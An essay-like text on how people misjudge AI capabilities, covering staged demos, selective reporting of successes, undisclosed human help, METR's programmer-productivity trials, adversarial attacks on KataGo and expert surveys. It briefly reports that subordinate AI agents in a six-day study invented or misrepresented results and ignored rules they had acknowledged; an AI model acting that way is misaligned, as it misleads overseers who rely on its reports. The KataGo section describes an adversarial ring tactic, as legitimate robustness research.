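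The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time, and published his results in 1907. In some trials the questioner did not know the answer, and in others Hans wore blinkers that kept him from seeing the questioner. Hans failed nearly every question under either condition. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly moved their heads very slightly when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. Pfungst kept doing it himself even after he had discovered it.

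The commission had looked for fraud, the only unflattering explanation they had thought of. Someone testing a chatbot can make the same mistake. Suppose a model guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions and changes its answer whenever the user types "Are you sure?" An expert who types this only after a wrong answer will always end up with the right answer. She could remove the cue by asking "Are you sure?" every time, or by having someone who doesn't know the answers ask the questions.

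Controls like Pfungst's can also confirm an impression. The owners of Rico, a border collie, reported that he knew the names of more than 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues laid out ten of the objects in one room while Rico waited with his owner in another. The owner then asked him to fetch two of them, one after the other. Nobody could give him a hint while he was in the room with the objects. Rico brought the right object 37 times out of 40, when he would have been right about four times by guessing.

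### Staging

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video in which a voice appears to respond immediately as a person draws, moves cups around and makes hand gestures. Google's staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, and added the voice afterwards. Google said in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the spoken conversation had never happened.

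In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and the voice announces a game of rock, paper, scissors. According to a Google blog post, staff had actually shown the model pictures of all three gestures together and asked what the person was doing, with the hint that it was a game. The model's answer was evidence that it could recognise the game from those pictures and the hint. The video also appeared to show it picking out the important moments from a moving scene and realising without a hint that they belonged to a game, but the answer was not evidence of either ability.

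Google and OpenAI have since released products that let users hold spoken conversations about live video, so the editing did not show that the other abilities were unattainable. A viewer who believed the video in 2023 would have overestimated that model, but its successors came close to what the video showed.

### Selection

If a system succeeds on one attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

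1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As noted earlier, a system with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). A system that succeeds only 1% of the time needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, which is not many for a company that can run hundreds of copies of a model at once.

Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most public evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics is biased because people usually hear only about the successes. He told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems,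 but that the company did not disclose how many.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to supply the missing number in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which presents 68 unsolved problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, and had to write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

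Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all the attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
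| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score of 3% describes the set as a whole, not Astra's chance on each problem. If Astra had a 3% chance on every attempt, the probability of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would be less than one in a billion. Astra could solve a few problems almost every time, while 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed. The formula above assumes the same chance on every attempt, so it would greatly exaggerate how much another twenty attempts would help on a typical problem in the set. It fits problems 548 and 571 better, because a single attempt at either would probably have failed.

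Reporting only the successful attempts would also make the work look almost 50 times cheaper than it was. Those 14 attempts cost about $4,600 in total, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also explain why they did not count a third success from the official run. Astra had disproved Erdős's conjecture in problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which he called perhaps his first serious problem. But the software had calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which were about half Astra's, and the solution had actually cost $405. A developer selling the model might well have counted this result as a success.

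Even a careful test can involve selection. Tao describes the First Proof project, whose organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Expert referees accepted at least one answer to seven of the ten. This is a strong result, but it counts a problem as solved if any system's answer passed, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

### Long tasks

Many useful tasks are longer than most demonstrations. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes ten steps about 90% of the time but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes a hundred steps about 90% of the time.

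An observer who watches ten steps can hardly tell these two systems apart. The weaker one performs them perfectly 90% of the time and the stronger one 99% of the time. A perfect performance therefore favours the stronger system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, although that system succeeds more than twice as often on the longer task.

The formula underestimates the success rate of a system that catches its own mistakes. If the weaker system corrected half of them in time, it would complete the hundred steps 61% of the time. But the formula can also overestimate success, because a system may lose track of its instructions as a task goes on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw both effects when they had AI agents (models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) work for six days. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or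 misrepresented a result, and each time the agent in charge noticed. But the agents also ignored rules they had acknowledged early on, such as how long to spend exploring ideas.

### Undisclosed human help

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. The company's scientists had asked it to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had given it five known ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, then narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said this had happened "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

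Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, sets out his account. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He says his group had also found the repeating pattern more than a year earlier and had told Claude about it.

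Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Mestre accepts that it may be a coincidence.

If Claude found the pattern without his help, its success is good evidence of ability, because it did in a day what took specialists much longer. The Copenhagen group would still deserve credit for finding the pattern first. If Claude learned from his drafts where to look, its success is much weaker evidence. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts and only the company can check what was in the training data.

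Claude could also have learned about the enzymes from sources other than private conversations. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, and claims credit only for recognising the pattern beside it. Nobody yet knows what the biological system does, or whether it can be used to edit genes, as was hoped in the announcement.

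Mathematicians have had similar disputes over published work. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that the company's researchers quickly withdrew the claim. GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published, which is useful but shows skill at searching rather than at proving theorems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

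The second case is less damaging, because mathematicians build on each other's ideas too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a legitimate solution may combine known techniques in a new way, and that experts can take a long time to decide how much of it is new. The first reports of a result therefore appear before anyone can judge its originality.

### Finished work

A complete research paper, with experiments, statistics and references, looks like the work of someone who knows how to do research. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether that impression is reliable when an AI agent does the work. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on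 each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus rented processors and web access. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

Anyone watching the agents would have had good reason to be impressed. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

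The agents started with reasonable ideas, some of them similar to the authors' own. They dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up negative findings. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings and concluded that none could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

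The papers looked finished, but both reviewers found the prose hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Better writing can hide even more. Tao describes proofs that are "too slickly written", in which the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A human author usually leaves signs of struggle, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that help the reader see where to slow down. Without these signs, a reader may be impressed by a proof and hardly notice its weakest step.

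Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether their harness had caused the failures, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and most of the failures recurred. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model on equal terms, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

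Ordinary peer review might have rated the agents' papers more favorably. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that reviewers accept. Acceptance is also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were much harder to satisfy with a paper that merely looked complete.

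### The first-step fallacy

People may also judge a system correctly but be wrong about where it will lead. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called one such mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. A system can keep improving without ever reaching that goal.

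In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using six grammatical rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. They suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. It took decades, and the programs that eventually translated well learned from huge collections of text instead of following handwritten rules.

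The obvious reply is that some paths were continuous. Demski's aeroplanes are one example, since the ones that later crossed oceans were developed from the same basic design. AI's progress in mathematics is a more recent one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top human experts. Epoch AI then predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's most famous problems.

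Dreyfus's argument is therefore a warning against relying on the first step alone. A forecaster also needs a reason to think the remaining steps resemble the ones already taken. In mathematics, the early and later problems were alike in an important way, because each required an answer or a proof that someone could check.

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that AI's announced proofs do not by themselves justify this prediction, because proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly note that their own test measures how well a model solves problems, but not how well it finds them. Tsimerman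 may be right about both proofs and definitions, but the record so far supports his forecast about proofs much better, and no computer can check whether a definition is insightful.

### When a poor showing misleads

A bad test can make people underestimate a system. Suppose one model solves a certain problem half the time, another never solves it, and a tester doesn't know which of the two they are testing. The first fails a single attempt with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, so one failure favours the second model by only 2 to 1. One verified success rules it out. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accordingly describes AI's best mathematical results as "an existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to research.

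Failures can also have many causes besides a lack of ability. The instructions may be unclear, the budget too small or the harness unsuitable, as Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate. In the Erdős test, a model could find a correct argument and still score nothing because it could not write the argument in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library.

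The low September score was soon out of date as a guide to what AI could solve. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that this shocked even the most determined sceptics of AI in mathematics. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra's 66 official failures therefore did not show that those problems were beyond AI, since several of them had solutions within two months.

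This does not make the earlier score a mistake, since that score measured what Astra could do alone with a fixed budget. A count of successful manuscripts cannot replace it unless we also know the number of problems tried and the cost. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report, dated two days after the release, that OpenAI had withdrawn some of the preprints from that release.

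Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed because nobody has asked the right question. One of Astra's ten results was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which settled whether finite structures can always approximate infinite ones of a certain kind. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an observer who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows. Users could have asked these models for a proof before the announcement. But learning that a problem has a solution, and which way the answer goes, is a considerable hint, so the later proofs do not show that either model would have succeeded without it.

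Repeated failure is better evidence than a single failure, especially when the testers have varied the conditions. A system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail twenty independent attempts in a row only 12% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues' second run was useful because it made a faulty harness a less likely explanation for the first two failures.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

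Adamczewski and Bloom list five things often missing from announcements of AI's mathematical results: the failures, the costs, the human help, the overlap with earlier work, and a comparison with other models. With small changes, their list applies to demonstrations of any kind, and the other cases suggest a few additions. If the presenter cannot or will not answer a question, the observer should assume neither the worst answer nor the most flattering one.

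- What exactly did the system receive, and what did it produce before anyone edited the result?
- Did the person asking the questions know the answers, and could she have given them away?
- How many tasks did the system attempt, how many times, and who chose which attempt to show?
- What did all the attempts cost, including the failures?
- What did people contribute before and during the performance?
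- Could the system have learned the answer, or most of it, from its training data?
- Would an older or simpler system have done as well?
- How often does the system succeed when the task is ten times as long?
- Has anyone examined the result who knows enough to reject it?
- If the system failed, would clearer instructions, a larger budget or a different harness have helped?
- What reason is there, apart from this success, to expect the next one?

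## How expert judgements have compared with measured results

An expert who cannot check everything about a system may still have a strong feeling about it, and in some professions such feelings are very accurate. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use this case to examine when professionals' intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists expected to disagree because Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive mistakes.

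Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" explains skilled intuition as recognition. A neonatal nurse notices a cue, even if she can't name it, and it reminds her of something she learned from earlier patients. Her intuition can be skilled only if the setting contains reliable cues and she has been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Sick babies do show early signs, and the nurse usually finds out within a day or so whether she was right. By contrast, a trader who has a feeling about a share price probably has nothing to recognise, because the price already reflects any public information that would have helped.

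An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has this kind of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. Someone who spends an afternoon with a chatbot may collect twenty good answers that fit together because they all draw on the same well-documented subject.

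### Cues and feedback when the system is an AI

Some judgements about AI meet both conditions quite well. A programmer who asks a model for a short piece of code can run it and learn within minutes whether it works. After several hundred requests, she probably has a good sense of which kinds that model can handle.

An expert may not have long to learn how to judge a particular model. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, or nearly five years of full-time work, while GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are only three and a half years apart. Most skills take far less practice than chess, as Kahneman and Klein point out, so users can learn a good deal about a model before its successor arrives. But some of what they learn stops being true. GPT-4 could hardly ever join the second letters of a list of words, a task that o1-preview, released about 18 months later, almost always got right.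 A user who had learned to treat this kind of failure as a sign of deeper weakness would have needed to start again. Some cues last longer, and an expert who knows how developers train the models is better able to guess which ones.

Judgements of general intelligence are much harder to check than judgements about specific tasks. A programmer finds out whether the code ran, but nobody can tell her whether she was right that the model is generally intelligent. At most, she may learn that she was too generous if a system that impressed her fails at something easy. She could get better feedback by writing down, before each new question, how likely the model is to answer it correctly, and then checking the result. This would teach her how well she understands the model, though she would still have to decide what its successes show about its general intelligence.

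Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" environment for a setting that teaches people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but did not wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. AI users may influence their own results in a milder way. A user who believes in a model is likely to rephrase a question until the answer improves, while a doubter stops after one bad answer and gives the model only easy work from then on. Each then sees results that support what they already believed.

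An expert may also be skilled at one part of a job and have little skill at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors tend to be good at checking hard figures and worse at spotting fraud. A mathematician can be an excellent judge of a proof but have no practice at inferring from a machine's proof what else the machine can do. She and her listeners can easily miss when she moves from the first judgement to the second.

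One way to miss it is to answer an easier question than the one asked. Kahneman and Klein describe a student called Julie, who could read fluently at the age of four, and ask people to guess her university grades. Most people think of grades that are as impressive as her early reading. But early reading predicts later grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to average. If both are measured in standard deviations (a unit of how widely people's scores spread), the best linear prediction is

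predicted grades = correlation × reading ability

Suppose the correlation between reading and grades is 0.3, an invented figure, and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, in about the top 2% of children. Her expected grades are only 0.6 standard deviations above average, or in about the top 27%. An expert who concludes from an astonishing proof that the model is astonishingly intelligent has made the same kind of guess as someone who predicts that Julie's grades will be as exceptional as her reading.

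### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming is a good place to test expert judgement because programmers use AI constantly and researchers can time them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a test in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large, public software projects and had worked on them for an average of five years.

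The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

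change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. When the study was over, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. These outsiders were even further from the truth:

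| Source of the figure | Change in working time | What it implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. This looks like fractionated expertise. Programmers constantly find out how long a task took, but a programmer who finishes one in 90 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

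The screen recordings suggest how the programmers lost time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it instead on writing requests, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

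The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points away from what the programmers believed. A more serious limitation is that they reported their own working times, though other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. They warn that AI might well speed up people starting something new or working on unfamiliar code.

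The trial is strong evidence that experts can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders their own work, even after many hours of using it, but much less direct evidence about judgements of intelligence. A brilliant new colleague could also slow down someone who knows a million lines of code by heart, because explaining the task would take longer than doing it. If the programmers had said that Claude was intelligent, the timings would not have shown that they were wrong.

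### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

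These figures probably understate the benefit, because the programmers who expected to gain the most from AI were the least willing to go without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take them twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI. Task times had become harder to measure too, since some programmers now worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

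METR concludes that programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than in its first trial, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. In the second trial, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, close to the 20% reduction that they and their colleagues had wrongly believed in a few months earlier. Their impression may have become roughly true by then without their judgement having improved.

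The evidence that programmers misjudged the earlier AI tools still stands, but the follow-up shows that such a mistake can become outdated almost as fast as the model. It also gives some support to the programmers who refused to work without AI. They may have been right that it helped them a great deal, and a trial they avoid cannot disprove it. METR still treats programmers' own estimates with caution because the first trial showed how inaccurate they can be.

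### A blind spot in Go

Games allow a more exact comparison because the winner is clear. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a program released in 2019, learned mostly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches many possible continuations. It plays far better than any human, and professionals have used it to practise against and to analyse games.

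Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. The second program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. Using this tactic, it won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the second program still won 36 games out of 50.

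The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it was not a strong player and lost to human amateurs. For most of a typical game that KataGo lost this way, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the same trick to beat several other leading programs.

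KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to the program's training. The original attacker then lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this defence in later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. The second was a strong Go program built on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design.

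Newly trained attackers beat all three defences. One attacker won 91% of its games against a KataGo version from December 2023 with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Another won 81% against the version that had been through nine rounds of training, using less than 5% of the computing power that version had needed. The program with the new network design also lost to the ring attack. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original, and human players found them all about equally easy to defend against.

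Few people could be better placed to judge an AI system than the professionals who used KataGo, because Go is a regular game with immediate results and they had years of experience and a huge number of games to study. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The likely reason is that strong players learn from positions that arise in good play, and no strong player would normally help an opponent build a giant ring. Although the professionals had learned a great deal about KataGo's usual moves, their experience had taught them almost nothing about how it would handle a ring.

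The professional Go players were right that KataGo plays ordinary games better than people do. It would have been a mistake to infer that it must also recognize when a group of stones is in danger, which weak human players can learn to do. Nobody had asked the professionals whether they thought KataGo had this weakness, so the case doesn't show that they held a false belief.

KataGo trained on many examples of the ring trick and still lost to variations of it. A person who had lost to the trick a few times, or had heard it explained, would probably recognise a slightly different ring. Someone who defines intelligence by how well a system generalises could reasonably count these later losses against KataGo, however well it normally plays. The first attack is weaker evidence, because people have blind spots too and might lose just as badly to an opponent who had practised against an exact copy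 of them.

The study shows that a system with an outstanding record can still have a simple weakness, and that a deliberate search can find one that experts missed in years of use. It can't show how common such weaknesses are in language models, which work differently and perform a much wider range of tasks. It also didn't test anyone's judgement of general intelligence, since KataGo can only play Go.

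### What researchers say when asked

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers directly whether they agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly through mailing lists and social media. The respondents worked in fields including language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science, and most had academic jobs.

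Only 29% agreed, and 3% agreed strongly. 40% thought future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. Respondents could also select which living creatures and machines on a list they considered intelligent. More of them selected ants than current language models, and fewer selected amoebas.

The respondents largely agreed about what intelligence requires. At least 83% selected each of three abilities, which were generalising to new kinds of situation, adapting, and reasoning. Between 54% and 59% thought current models lacked each of these. Most (62%) did not think any existing test measures intelligence adequately, so they presumably relied at least partly on their overall impressions.

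Senior researchers were less likely to agree that current models are intelligent: 23% did, compared with about 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers. Yet these groups chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the models met them. Senior researchers may have been wiser because they had seen earlier waves of enthusiasm come to nothing. They may also have used the models less, or been slower to change their minds. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the relationship between seniority and the answers was fairly weak. Højer and colleagues also tested many such relationships, which makes it more likely that some appeared by chance.

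The 16% of respondents who said they aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to call current models intelligent. Wanting to succeed may have made them more generous, but it is equally possible that people who already think machines can be intelligent are more likely to try to build them. Respondents who studied how technology and society interact were especially likely to disagree strongly, and they may have had their own reasons to resist the word. Working in the field did not by itself make people more favourable, since about 73% of those who gave "AI" as their main research area disagreed.

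These results describe one group at one time. The respondents volunteered, and most worked in Europe or North America. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about intelligence. Respondents also had to say whether models were "intelligent", which is not quite the same as generally intelligent, and they had no middle option if they thought intelligence comes in degrees.

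The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and sought views from the wider community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people answered the survey, about two-thirds of them academics and just over half from North America.

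In a post about the results, Teun van der Weij notes that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. According to The Decoder, the panel's own reasons for doubt included the systems' trouble with long-term planning, their inability to keep learning and their lack of a humanlike memory for events.

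The 76% figure is a forecast about a method, not a judgement of any existing system. A respondent could think that the best model of early 2025 was already impressive and still doubt that more data and computing power would be enough. The forecast will also be hard to score because developers have since relied more heavily on training models to reason through problems, and people could disagree about whether that counts as a new approach.

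Surveys can show how widely experts share an impression and which experts tend to have it, but not whether it is correct, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. The 71% majority against calling the models intelligent also carries less weight than it would if the 215 judgements were independent, since researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. But the surveys do undermine the claim that experts in general had recognised AGI by early 2025, because most respondents had not.

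### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Unlike verdicts on intelligence, forecasts can be checked against later events. In one of the most famous, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took 40 years. Simon had already helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic, and he later studied how chess masters think. Kahneman and Klein use his account of intuition as recognition.

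He could have had a very accurate impression of his own program and still made this mistake. Nobody had built a strong chess program before, so nothing in his experience could have taught him how long the remaining steps would take. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, he had neither reliable cues nor feedback. They say the same of experts who make long-term political forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked such forecasts for many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

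More recent forecasters have often underestimated progress instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. LeCun made the same mistake in his claim about the object on the table, as did the ARC Prize Foundation when it expected models to keep needing more moves than people to finish its puzzle games.

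The machine learning experts who predicted METR's first result in 2025 were far too optimistic about how much AI would help people with real work, whereas the institute's panel was too cautious about scores on fixed tests, so experts have not simply shifted from optimism to pessimism. Both mistakes make sense if models' test scores improve faster than their usefulness in people's jobs. Becker and colleagues similarly suggest that their METR result is some evidence that models are less capable in practice than common benchmarks imply.

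A handful of famous failures can't establish how good experts are at forecasting, since people remember a spectacular mistake better than a sensible prediction that came true. To find out, researchers need many forecasts, recorded in advance and stated as probabilities. One common way to score them is the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 without knowing anything. An expert who always says 90% scores 0.09 if she is right nine times out of ten. If she is right only six times out of ten, she scores 0.33, which is worse than the person who knows nothing.

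Regularly scoring experts' predictions would give people who judge AI systems some of the feedback they now lack. An expert who accurately predicts what next year's models will do has shown that she understands something about them, which gives others a reason to take her other opinions more seriously. But she could forecast every benchmark result perfectly and still have no special insight into whether the system that achieves those results is generally intelligent.
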